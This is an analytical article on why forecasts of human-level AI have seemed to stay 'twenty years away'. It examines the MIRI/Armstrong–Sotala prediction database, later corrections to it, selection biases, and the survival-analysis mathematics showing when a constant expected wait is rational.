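# "Always Twenty Years Away": Constant Waiting Times in Predictions of Human-Level AI

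## What it means for a prediction to stay the same number of years away

Human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and their definitions differ in detail. People have forecast its arrival since the first computers of the 1940s, and so many have put it about two decades ahead that people joke that it is twenty years away and always will be. Engineers tell the same joke about fusion power. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, call the claim that AI is always 15 to 25 years off a "folk theorem" and find some support for it in a database of public predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes the expected date as receding by one year per year.

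Bostrom also gives a reason to be suspicious of the number. He calls two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change, because it is near enough to hold an audience yet far enough off that a series of breakthroughs nobody can quite picture might have happened by then. Shorter predictions are easier to check, since most technologies that will matter greatly in five or ten years are already in limited use. Twenty years may also be about what remains of a typical forecaster's career, which limits the damage from being wrong. These reasons applied equally in 1970 and 2010, so a forecaster who followed them would have given the same waiting time in both years.

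Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made the much-quoted prediction that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the sentence to 1965, the year of Simon's book *The Shape of Automation*, and AGIRecord, a website that logs AI predictions, lists it as a forecast for 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, dates it to 1960. The book reused earlier work, which would account for both dates. *Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems* lists an essay on whether machines will manage the corporation among the book's three subjects, and Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, dates that essay to 1960. The same words could therefore mean 1980 or 1985, depending on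 which printing someone read.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI at all, because in the same passage Simon expects people to keep a comparative advantage in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. That doubt seems too strong. Comparative advantage, as Langlois explains, depends on who is relatively better at a task, so people can have it in some jobs even if machines are absolutely better at every job. Simon also distinguished what machines could do technologically from what would make economic sense. Gray (1970), who reviewed the book for the *Michigan Daily*, took at face value the claim that machines could replace people in every function of an organisation in less than twenty-five years.

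No such machine existed in 1985. Suppose that someone had then looked at the state of the field and again predicted one in twenty years. Twenty years of waiting ought to bring the machine twenty years closer, but it also gives forecasters evidence about how hard the task is. Bostrom's main explanation for the slow progress is that the technical difficulties proved greater than the pioneers foresaw, and anyone who discovers that a job is harder than it looked should move the completion date back. The question is whether these two effects could cancel exactly, so that a forecaster who had learned from the wait would still say twenty years.

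### Three ways a forecast can move

The table shows the waiting time that each of three imaginary forecasters gives in 1970, 1990 and 2010, with the implied arrival date in brackets.

| Forecast made in | Constant waiting time | Fixed date | Growing waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 20 years (1990) | 60 years (2030) | 20 years (1990) |
| 1990 | 20 years (2010) | 40 years (2030) | 30 years (2020) |
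| 2010 | 20 years (2030) | 20 years (2030) | 40 years (2050) |

A single row is not enough to tell the forecasters apart. In 1970, the forecaster with the constant waiting time and the one with the growing waiting time make the same prediction. In 2010, the constant and fixed-date forecasters make the same prediction, although the constant forecaster has already been wrong twice and the fixed date has not yet arrived.

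Real forecasters have produced at least two of these patterns. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Armstrong and Sotala quote, called it one of his "consistent" predictions that a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, by 2029. That is a fixed date. The mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, is a messier case, and Muehlhauser collected his successive statements. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of about 13 to 30 years and a central date of 1979. In 1962 he said 1978. In 1965 he committed himself only to "more probable than not" before the end of the century, and in 1970 he said about 1994, give or take ten years. His waiting time thus went from 20 years to 16 and then up to 24. The date stood almost still for three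 years and then slipped by sixteen years in the next eight. (The target changed too, from a useful brain to a machine far beyond any human, so the comparison is loose.)

Recent forecasts don't fit any of the columns. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that over the past five years expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. When the predicted date moves earlier, the waiting time shrinks by more than one year per year.

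### What can stand behind "in twenty years"

To work out when a forecaster should change a predicted date, we need the forecaster's full probability distribution, not just its median. As a simple made-up example, suppose that at the start of 1970 a forecaster considers a hundred equally likely futures. Human-level AI arrives in the 1970s in 20 of them, in the 1980s in 30, in the 1990s in 20, and in each of the three decades from 2000 to 2030 in 10. Within each decade, every year is equally likely.

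The *survival function*, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. Here S is 0.8 after ten years, 0.5 after twenty, 0.3 after thirty and 0.2 after forty. The *hazard* is the chance per year that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The machine arrives in 1970 in two of the hundred futures, so the hazard that year is 2%. By 1980, 80 futures are left, and the machine arrives that year in three of them, so the hazard is 3.75%. In 1990 it arrives in two of the remaining 50, so the hazard is 4%.

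The *median remaining time* is the further wait within which the event has a 50% chance of happening. In 1970 it is 20 years, because the machine arrives by 1990 in half the futures. The *mean remaining time*, m(t), is the average further wait over all futures in which the machine has not yet arrived. In 1970 it is 24 years, a little longer than the median because a few late arrivals raise the average.

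If twenty years pass without a machine, the forecaster strikes out the 50 futures in which it had arrived and keeps the other 50 in the same proportions. Of these, 20 have the machine in the 1990s and 10 in each decade after that, so the halfway point falls in 2005. The median remaining time is now 15 years and the mean is 17. If there is still no machine by 2010, both are 10 years. The forecaster's median date has moved from 1990 to 2005 to 2020, and someone who saw only those three dates might well find the forecasts ridiculous, but the forecaster has only removed the futures that failed to happen.

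Such a forecaster is *coherent*, which means obeying the rules of probability at each date and changing forecasts between dates only by conditioning on what was learned. The slipping date is not a bias that the forecaster should have corrected in advance, because the 1970 forecast already allowed for it. The mean arrival date in that forecast was 1994. In the half of the futures where the machine came before 1990, the mean was 1981, and in the other half it was 2007. The average of those two dates is 1994. Anybody still waiting in 1990 is in the second half, so the mean arrival date is now 2007.

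Real forecasters learn more than that human-level AI has not yet arrived. They see programs work on toy problems and fail on large ones, or a method improve every year for a decade. A coherent forecaster uses such news to revise the probabilities of the remaining arrival dates, which can move the predicted date earlier or later. What a coherent forecaster should have said in 1990 therefore depends on what they believed in 1970 and what happened in between.

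This is why a bare "in twenty years" conveys so little. It may be a median, a mean or the single likeliest date. Simon's "within twenty years" reads more like an outer limit, in which case his median was earlier still. Even two forecasters with the same median may have to give quite different answers later. A letter printed by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, quotes the computer scientist Nils Nilsson as writing that many in the field expect machines to equal human abilities "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty". People who hold that view and learn nothing except that the machine is late can have at most thirty years left to wait after the first twenty, and at most ten after forty, so they cannot keep saying "twenty" for long. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, told a reporter in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years", according to Muehlhauser. Someone with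 that range could wait for decades and still think it might take centuries more.

The machine may also never arrive. If it never comes in five of the ten futures that the example places in the 2020s, the mean wait in 1970 becomes infinite, because even a small share of infinite waits makes the average infinite. The median is still 20 years in 1970, 15 in 1990 and 10 in 2010, so it is the safer number to quote and compare for anyone who gives "never" some chance. But the median also stops being finite once "never" becomes the majority of the remaining futures. Those five futures are 5% of the total in 1970, 25% of what is left in 2010, and the majority after 2020.

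Good's 1959 forecast shows how easily a prediction's condition gets lost. His estimate of 20 years applied only "if it is done during the next 100 years", which he thought "odds on". Suppose that "odds on" meant 60%, and that his range of 13 to 30 years had a two-thirds chance of being right, with the remaining third split evenly between earlier and later dates. Then the chance of a machine within 30 years was five-sixths of 60%, or 50%. His median would then be 30 years, not the 20 that a reader would naturally write down. Armstrong and Sotala had to assign every prediction in their database a single "median AI" date, which is a reasonable way to make predictions comparable but leaves out conditions like Good's.

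### One forecaster and a crowd

The joke is about a whole field, but its accusation only fits a person who keeps repeating the same number and does not learn. Whether one person's successive forecasts are coherent is a separate question from whether a crowd of different people gives the same average forecast at different dates.

Suppose Ann predicts in 1970 that human-level AI will arrive in 1990, Bea predicts in 1990 that it will arrive in 2010, and Carl predicts in 2010 that it will arrive in 2030. If each of them makes only one prediction, the waiting time stays at exactly 20 years even though nobody has revised a forecast, so we can't use the record to test whether any one person's forecasts are coherent. The average waiting time can also stay the same when people change their minds considerably. Two people who both said 20 years in 1970 might say 5 and 35 in 1990, which still average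 20.

The average prediction also depends on who makes predictions publicly. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, notes that people seldom write books about how exciting things will not happen for a while. The earliest survey that Muehlhauser found, from 1972, suggests how large this effect could be. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The median answer was therefore between 20 and 50 years, well beyond the best-known predictions of the period. If the people who publish in each decade are mostly those who expect human-level AI in about twenty years, the average published prediction will stay near twenty years whatever their colleagues think.

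Predictions made at different dates may not be about the same event. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median predictions were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A change in the usual definition could shift the average prediction by decades, or keep it the same while opinions changed, without anyone noticing.

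A steady average can still be informative. Bea could read what Ann had written and see that it had failed. If she arrived at twenty years by the same reasoning, the field has ignored some evidence, even though neither woman has contradicted herself. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* compares public predictions from before 2000 with later ones, finds the waiting times much alike, and counts this as weak support for the idea that incentives shape forecasts more than information does. The support does seem weak, because the comparison is between two largely different sets of people. Faulting a single forecaster would require at least two forecasts by the same person about the same event, preferably with probabilities, and some idea of what that person learned in between. Good's series comes fairly close to meeting this standard, but Simon's famous sentence alone does not, because it is one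 forecast published on two dates.

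## The record of public predictions since the 1950s

Most of what people cite as evidence for the twenty-year pattern goes back to a single database. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for statements about the future of AI, and they found 257 from 1950 to 2012. According to Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), a blog post with the first results, the definition of a prediction was loose enough to include philosophical arguments, such as the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Armstrong could extract a date for human-level AI from 95 of the 257.

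Very few of those 95 forecasters attached a probability to a year. Some gave ranges, some reported surveys, and some predicted childlike or superintelligent machines. Armstrong had to assign each one a single "median" year, and he published his rules with the spreadsheet in *AI timeline prediction data*. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey. If a forecaster dated only a machine less or more capable than human-level AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged, because the list had about as many of one kind as of the other.

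The awkward cases were phrases like "within thirty years". Read as a range, this gives a midpoint of 15 years, and read as a deadline it gives 30. Armstrong looked at extracts from the texts and made a judgement each time. Those judgements matter for the twenty-year pattern, as a little arithmetic shows. A forecast of "within forty years" becomes 20 years if it is a range and stays at 40 if it is a deadline, while "within twenty years" becomes 10 or stays at 20. The same sentence can therefore land inside the cluster or outside it. (One of the 95 predictions is Armstrong's own, from 2007, for AI in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert prediction and says he no longer stands by it.)

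### The cluster and its size

Armstrong and Sotala split the 95 predictions into 62 by "experts" and 33 by "non-experts". Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert predictions (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, for a total of 34 of 95 (36%). Excluding the 12 predictions of more than 75 years raises that overall share to about 40%.

So although around twenty years is the most common answer, nearly two thirds of the predictions lie outside the range that made the database famous, often far outside it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives the standard deviation of the predictions as 26 years, even after excluding every date beyond 2100.

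In the database, 36% of predictions fall 16 to 25 years ahead. Most sets of guesses have a peak somewhere, so a smooth curve with a peak is a better comparison than an even spread. If the waiting times followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with half of them below 25 years and about two thirds between 12.5 and 50, roughly a quarter would fall in that range even if nobody favored it. The database has perhaps ten more predictions there than this curve would give. The excess would look larger against an even spread between 0 and 75 years, which would put only 13% in the range. Armstrong and Sotala describe the expert figure as weak evidence that experts prefer the range, which seems about right.

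They were more struck by two resemblances. The waiting times in expert predictions had almost the same distribution as those in non-expert predictions, and as those in 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. Most of these 15 predated the "AI winter", the slump in funding and confidence of the 1980s and 1990s. If today's experts predict like amateurs, and like people known to have been wrong, they are probably making the same mistakes. Both resemblances have since come into doubt.

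### The "expert" column

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies when human-level AI might arrive, could not find a column in the public spreadsheet that divided people into experts and non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reports that the comparison used a column recording how each person had arrived at the prediction. One possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant either an expert relying on unexplained intuition or a non-expert relying on experts' opinions. Exactly 62 predictions had that label and 33 did not, the same numbers as the supposed experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the mistake and attributed it to a misunderstanding between the two authors about what the data meant.

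An AI researcher who gave reasons for a forecast could thus end up among the non-experts. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks all appear in both groups, because they sometimes gave reasons and sometimes didn't. Grace also found that the "expert" group excluded the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel but included the journalist Brad Darrach. Darrach's 1970 article in *Life* attributed a forecast of three to eight years to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, but according to Muehlhauser, Minsky later said that Darrach had made the quotation up.

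The error doesn't affect the cluster, because 34 of the 95 predictions fall 16 to 25 years ahead however the forecasters are classified. But the data no longer support the finding that experts and amateurs predict alike. They show only that forecasters who cite reasons give about the same dates as those who don't. Sotala argues that the wider conclusion about poor expert prediction still holds, since experts contradict one another, many of their past predictions have failed, and psychologists would expect expertise to be hard to acquire in a field with so little feedback. These are fair points about accuracy, but they don't show whether experts are especially likely to predict a date twenty years away.

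Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the predictors' occupations, and Grace published the result. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general intelligence rather than other branches of AI. The last column of the table, which is not Armstrong's, gives the smallest whole-number group sizes that reproduce all his percentages, including those for the four groups combined. These sizes are close to the ones AI Impacts lists for its version of the data.

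| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Counts that fit the percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 7 and 1 of 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 6 and 5 of 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 7 and 3 of 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 1 and 4 of 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 21 and 13 of 58 |

Armstrong read these figures as showing that every group except "others" still favours dates 10 to 25 years ahead, as far as such sparse data can show anything. The 13% for "others" represents one person. If the counts are right, AGI researchers and futurists made 14 of the 21 predictions in that range, although they are slightly less than half of the people. Among the other AI researchers, almost as many put human-level AI more than 75 years away as put it 10 to 25 years away.

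Predictions also cluster less tightly around twenty years in this version than in the original analysis. In the original, 36% of predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead, while the band containing the same share here is about 50% wider. This may be partly because the two versions contain different predictions and partly because they convert the wording of predictions into dates differently.

### AI Impacts' second look

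Both differences come from a thorough edit of the database. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the editors removed duplicates, summaries of surveys, statements that were not really about general AI, and entries that seemed to have been collected in a biased way. They also removed repeat predictions by the same person within ten years and added a few predictions that the original search had missed, which left 65 in total.

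AI Impacts also replaced the single "median" year with the earliest year in which, according to each statement, human-level AI was more likely than not. This rule treats "within about 100 years" and "in about 100 years" as the same prediction of 100 years, whereas a midpoint rule could put them 50 years apart. But someone who remarks that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000, even if they expect it much sooner. The median year is 2037 under AI Impacts' reading and 2030 under Armstrong's.

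In the cleaned data, the correlation between the date of a prediction and its waiting time is 0.13. This is close to zero, so waiting times have shown only a slight tendency to lengthen over the decades. If everyone had predicted the same calendar year for human-level AI, the correlation would be −1, because the wait would shrink by one year per year.

Because forecasters disagree by decades, the correlation between the year of writing and the predicted waiting time would be well short of −1 even if the field's expected date had never changed. As a rough calculation, suppose the predicted years have a standard deviation of 26 years and don't depend on when people wrote, and the years of writing have a standard deviation of 14, which is a guess from how the predictions are spread over time. The correlation would then be −14/√(14² + 26²), or about −0.47. The observed correlation of 0.13 is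 far from that, which counts against the idea that the field had a fixed date in mind. The argument is weaker if the few predictions that lie centuries ahead are included. With a standard deviation of 70 years instead of 26, the expected correlation is only −0.2.

AI Impacts also compared predictions from before 2000 with later ones. For any given waiting time, the shares of the two groups that expected human-level AI within it differ by at most about 15 percentage points. A gap of that size could easily be chance, because the samples are small. Going by the group sizes on the same page, there are about 18 predictions from before 2000 and 41 from later. With so few predictions, the usual test for a difference between two distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) would not find a significant difference at the 5% level until the gap reached about 38 points. Waiting times could therefore have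 changed noticeably around 2000, and the two groups would still have looked "similar".

The database contains one sign that waiting times have lengthened somewhat. All six of its predictions from before 1980 have waiting times shorter than 30 years, the median for the whole set. If each early forecaster had been equally likely to fall on either side of the median, the chance of this would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. This suggests that the early forecasters who published dates were more optimistic than their successors. Six predictions are very few, however, and AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* contrasts them with the 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists, whose 63 respondents (by its count) were no more optimistic than people in recent surveys.

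Some early pessimists are missing from the record because they gave no date. *AI timeline predictions* points out that no prediction from before the 1990s has a waiting time of more than fifty years. In the early days of computing, people who doubted that human-level AI was coming tended to call it impossible, whereas later doubters more often said it would take a century or two. The record may therefore exaggerate how much the average opinion has moved towards longer waits, since some of the later doubters could have been just as sceptical in 1965.

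### Why failed predictions are a misleading sample

AI Impacts argues that comparing failed predictions with all predictions is biased, although the similarity between them at first seems to be the most damaging result for forecasters. It illustrates the bias with an imaginary field in which people have always split their predictions equally between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. The table shows one forecaster of each kind in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, and assumes that the machine has not arrived by the end of 2010.

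| Prediction made in | "In ten years" | "In twenty years" | "In thirty years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | failed (1990) | failed (2000) | failed (2010) |
| 1990 | failed (2000) | failed (2010) | still open (2020) |
| 2000 | failed (2010) | still open (2020) | still open (2030) |

Six predictions have failed, three made for ten years ahead, two for twenty and one for thirty. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions made. Nobody in this field has changed their forecasting habits; short predictions are overrepresented among the failures because they reach their dates sooner.

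Suppose that in 2010 somebody adds that year's new predictions and finds that the complete set has the same proportions as the failures, three to two to one. The nine old predictions are evenly divided, so the new ones have to make up the whole difference. That takes at least nine new predictions, in which case six would be for ten years, three for twenty and none for thirty. The forecasters of 2010 would have to be predicting much shorter waits than their predecessors did.

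The bias is serious only when typical waiting times are about as long as the gaps between predictions. If batches of predictions were a hundred years apart, all the predicted dates in the older batch would have passed, and the failures would be a fair sample of past predictions. In the MIRI database, waiting times and gaps are both around twenty years, so the bias matters.

This puts two of Armstrong and Sotala's observations at odds. If people have always given the same spread of waiting times, the failed predictions should have shorter waiting times than the full set, so if the two look alike, the spread has probably changed. The most likely explanation is that 15 failures are too few to show the difference. AI Impacts adds that directly comparing predictions from before and after 2000, though also weak evidence, is a better guide to whether forecasters have changed. To the extent that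 the two periods look alike and the earlier methods were poor, the similarity still counts against the later methods.

### Who made the predictions

Muehlhauser went through the same 65 predictions and found that about 70% of them come from three groups. Five are by the earliest AI scientists, from before 1971. Another 18 are by a fairly close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s to discuss transhumanism and the technological singularity, or who corresponded with people there. The largest group, 23, comes from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel carried out in 2011 and 2012. That leaves 19 others. (Muehlhauser gives 29, but the four numbers would then add up to 75.)

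Kruel's respondents ranged from the mathematician Timothy Gowers to Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But they answered much the same questions within about two years of each other, so more than a third of the database is close to being a single survey. Similar waiting times from 23 people in 2011 would show what was common that year, but not whether waiting times had stayed the same since 1970.

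They also did not all have the same machine in mind. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* quotes two of the interviews. The AI researcher Pei Wang took human-level AI to mean a system that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person, regardless of what it could do, while Nils Nilsson chose to predict when machines would be able to do around 80% of human jobs. If they had only written a date on a form, nobody would have known that they were answering different questions.

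Muehlhauser counts only three predictions between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all extrapolated from trends in computing power. In his reading of the histories, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, because they had learned from the field's earlier disappointments. It is therefore hard to establish from this database that AI was "always" twenty years away, since hardly anyone in it gave a date for two decades. If most researchers in those years thought the question premature, the field's expected wait may well have jumped after 1973 and come down later, and the published dates would not show it.

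The search could also have shaped the sample. The people who assembled the database worked for an organisation that had created LessWrong, the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared, and one of the organisation's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the futurists of the 1990s. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from other circles, such as academic machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts. He found several forecasts that should have been included but were not. For these reasons he advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the data.

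The average predicted wait could stay steady by accident if the mix of people making predictions changed. The cleaned set has no AGI researchers before 2000 and 13 afterwards. In predictions since 2000, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI in 2033, and the median researcher in other parts of AI expected it in 2051. The 2051 date means a wait of about 40 to 50 years for people writing between 2000 and 2012. The seven AI researchers from before 2000 had a median date of 1988. Since the database starts in 1950, most of them cannot have expected to wait more than 38 years, and many probably expected to wait about 20. It looks as though AI researchers outside AGI came to expect longer waits, but the overall average doesn't show this because a new, more optimistic group kept it down. This is only a possibility, since the earlier group has just seven people.

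### Public statements and private opinions

All these forecasters, except perhaps those Kruel interviewed, chose to speak up. AI Impacts tried to estimate how much difference that makes by comparing seven surveys, counting Kruel's interviews as two, with public statements from similar groups. In three cases the survey median fell within the range for the matching statements. In the other four it was 2 years earlier, 7 years later, 11 years later and 23 years later. The dataset page says surveys typically give dates about a decade later than public statements, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts the difference at somewhat less.

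The gap between public predictions and survey answers may exist partly because exciting news has more appeal, and partly because people are more inclined to state a view in public when they think others don't share it. The real gap could be wider than the estimate. Survey respondents are usually asked for the year by which they think AI is as likely as not to exist, but someone speaking in public may mention a later year only because the conversation was about that year, and AI Impacts had to record it.

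A second kind of selection affects surveys as well. People who expect rapid progress in a field are more likely to enter it, so even a fair poll of AI researchers would lean towards early dates. AI Impacts guesses that this could make the median date around two decades earlier in groups that attract optimists, a larger effect than selection by publication.

If the usual public prediction is twenty years and comparable people who answer surveys say thirty, then "twenty years away" was never quite the opinion of the field. This gap does less to explain why the number should stay the same. If public predictions were always ten years shorter than the field's opinion, they would still change with it, and a field that went from forty years to thirty would go from thirty to twenty in print. For the number to hold steady while opinion changed, the people who made public predictions would have to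 be mainly those who expected about twenty years. The database has no matching surveys for most of the period, so we cannot tell from it whether this happened.

The database also provides little evidence about individuals. AI Impacts removed repeat predictions only when the same person had made them less than ten years apart, so someone who said "twenty years" and said it again two decades later could still appear twice. But there can be few such pairs, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, and the comparisons of waiting times pool everyone's predictions.

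### An established bias?

The pattern is nevertheless now treated as a standard fact about AI forecasting. The 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation, states that early expert surveys revealed a "persistent 15-to-25-year horizon bias", with experts putting human-level AI about two decades away whenever they were asked. It also repeats the finding that expert predictions are indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from failed past predictions, without mentioning the error in the expert column.

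As evidence of the bias, the review cites the 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues. That paper is not independent evidence, because its section on dates summarises the 2012 analysis of the same 95 predictions. It also appeared two years before Grace found the mistake. The data are mainly public statements, with a few survey results. The paper describes a "strong tendency" to predict AI within 15 to 25 years, but its figure for this is "over a third of all predictions". The support for calling the bias "persistent" is weaker still, because the record contains only three predictions between 1971 and 1992.

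Using the cleaned data, AI Impacts reached a much milder conclusion. It found weak evidence that predictions cluster around twenty years, and little evidence that bias is the cause. This conclusion fits the data better, because calling the cluster a bias assumes that forecasters should have predicted something else from the same information, and a count of waiting times cannot establish that.

Surveys are an odd place to look for the pattern. Sarma and colleagues observe that the median answer in a 2023 survey, 2047, was still within the usual two-decade window, at 24 years away, and they leave open whether this reflects real progress or the old habit of predicting that wait. But they also report that the median in the previous year's survey was 13 years later, which works out to 2060, a wait of 38 years.

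## When a constant waiting time is exactly right

Repeating "in twenty years" is a mistake only if the forecaster should have changed the number. AI Impacts remarks that some reasonable beliefs about the date of human-level AI "look the same after seeing time pass", which would make an unchanging forecast weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. It doesn't say which beliefs. If the forecast is a mean, exactly one such belief exists for each waiting time, and it can be found with a short calculation.

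### How the expected wait changes

Suppose that the machine has not arrived by time t, so that the mean remaining time is m(t) and the hazard is h(t). Consider the next short stretch of time, of length dt. The forecaster has to wait through that stretch in any case. With probability h(t)dt the machine arrives during it, and there is nothing left to wait for. With probability 1 − h(t)dt it doesn't arrive, and the expected further wait is then m(t + dt). Adding these up gives

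m(t) = dt + (1 − h(t)dt) × m(t + dt).

(If the machine arrives partway through the stretch, the wait is a little shorter than dt, but this error vanishes as dt shrinks.) Moving the terms around gives

m(t + dt) − m(t) = h(t)m(t + dt)dt − dt,

and dividing by dt and letting it shrink to zero gives the rate at which the mean wait changes:

m′(t) = h(t)m(t) − 1.

The −1 accounts for the year that has passed. The other term, h(t)m(t), is what we add to the mean wait when we rule out the futures in which the machine would have arrived by now, since only the later ones remain. In the example of the hundred futures, the hazard in 1970 was 2% and the mean wait was 24 years. Their product is 0.48, so the wait was shrinking by 0.52 years per year. By 1980 the hazard had risen to 3.75% and the mean wait had fallen to 18.75 years. The product was now 0.70, so the wait was shrinking by only 0.30 years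 per year.

If the mean wait stays at a constant c, then m′(t) = 0, so h(t) × c = 1 and the hazard is 1/c at every moment. A forecaster whose mean wait is always 20 years must therefore believe that the chance of arrival is always 5% a year. In that case, the two effects of waiting cancel exactly. Each year that passes without the machine arriving takes one year off the wait, but it also rules out a 5% chance of saving 20 years, which adds one year back.

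It remains to find the survival function. With a hazard of 1/c, S(t) loses a share 1/c of its value per year, so S′(t) = −S(t)/c. Now multiply S(t) by e^(t/c) and differentiate the product. The result is S′(t)e^(t/c) + S(t)e^(t/c)/c, which is zero, so the product never changes. It equals 1 at the start, when the machine has certainly not arrived yet, and therefore

S(t) = e^(−t/c).

The exponential distribution is the only distribution with a constant mean remaining time. It is *memoryless*, meaning that if the mean is c years, the chance of waiting at least another s years is e^(−s/c) however long one has already waited.

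### Why the expected date recedes

The expected arrival date is today's date plus the mean wait, t + m(t). Its rate of change is 1 + h(t)m(t) − 1, which simplifies to h(t)m(t). Neither factor can be negative, so the expected date can move earlier only because of news, not merely because time passes. In the memoryless case the product is always 1, so the date recedes by one year per year, as Bostrom described.

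By the same formula, if someone's expected date stays fixed for years while they learn only that the machine hasn't arrived, h(t)m(t) must be zero. They must therefore have thought it impossible for the machine to arrive during those years. Anyone who gave an early arrival some chance should have moved their expected date a little later when it failed to happen, unless encouraging news made up for it.

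As with the hundred futures, a forecaster who expects the date to slip has no reason to move it in advance, because the chance of an early arrival balances the expected slip. Suppose a forecaster's median is always 20 years away, which makes the mean wait about 28.9 years. There is a 96.6% chance that the machine doesn't arrive in the coming year, and the expected date then moves one year later. There is a 3.4% chance that it does arrive, about 28.4 years before the expected date. Weighted by their chances, the two changes are 0.966 × 1 and 0.034 × 28.4, both about 0.97 years, so they cancel. The forecast is right on average, although it moves later in about 29 years out of 30.

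### What "twenty years" then means

If the median wait is always 20 years, the hazard h satisfies e^(−20h) = 1/2, so h is ln 2/20, or about 3.5% a year. The mean wait is 1/h, which is the 28.9 years given above. If "twenty years" is the mean instead, the hazard is 5% a year and the median is 13.9 years. The table shows what each reading implies about the chance of arrival.

| Chance of arrival within | If 20 years is the median | If 20 years is the mean |
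|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16% | 22% |
| 10 years | 29% | 39% |
| 20 years | 50% | 63% |
| 40 years | 75% | 86% |

Someone with a constant median of 20 years is committed to more than "twenty years" suggests in conversation. They have to think there is nearly a one in three chance of human-level AI within ten years, and a one in four chance that it takes more than forty. The most likely year is always the next one, at 3.4%, compared with about 1.8% for the twentieth year. The twentieth year is less likely because human-level AI can first arrive then only if it hasn't arrived in the previous nineteen.

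The memoryless distribution with a median of 20 years puts only 17% of the probability between 15 and 25 years ahead. A forecaster who means "probably between 15 and 25 years from now, and almost certainly not in the next ten" therefore can't use it to defend a constant wait. The 17% figure gives a way to check whether someone who keeps saying "twenty years" holds the belief that would justify it.

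### The atom that is always 25 years from decay

Radioactive atoms are the standard physical example of a constant hazard. Promethium-145 has a half-life of 17.7 years, so an atom has an even chance of decaying within that time, and its mean remaining life is 17.7/ln 2, or about 25.5 years. An atom that has already lasted a century is exactly as likely to decay in the next year as a new one. In an online discussion of AI forecasts, someone answered the joke about fusion power by pointing out that the decay of a promethium-145 atom is always 25 years away too.

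Another participant objected that physicists expect a constant waiting time for promethium. The state of physics would be worrying if physicists had predicted that a radioactive sample would decay in a fixed time and then kept postponing the date without changing their hypotheses.

The objection is correct about a sample of many atoms. Of a million promethium-145 atoms, about 500,000 should be left after 17.7 years, give or take a thousand. If all of them were still there, the physicists would have the half-life badly wrong. But the arrival of human-level AI is a single event, so it is more like the decay of one atom, which can survive several half-lives even if the physicists have the half-life right.

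The remark about hypotheses contains a better argument. Physicists can keep quoting the same half-life for an old atom because they have measured it on many others and seen that half of the survivors decay in each further half-life. If one promethium atom survives for 70 years, which has a chance of about 6%, they learn almost nothing new about promethium. Forecasters have no such measurements for human-level AI, so one who started in 1956 with a hazard of 3.5% a year was guessing, and 70 years without such a machine is a reason to doubt the guess. The atom shows that a constant wait can be rational, but a forecaster also needs some reason to be nearly as sure of the hazard as a physicist is.

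### A constant median is not quite enough

Forecasters more often give a median than a mean, and here the mathematics leaves a gap. If the median remaining time is always c, half of the surviving probability must disappear in every stretch of c years:

S(t + c) = S(t)/2 for every t.

The exponential 2^(−t/c) satisfies this, but so does 2^(−t/c) multiplied by any function that repeats every c years, provided that S(t) starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard can therefore rise and fall in a cycle of length c, as long as it adds up to ln 2 (about 0.693) over each cycle.

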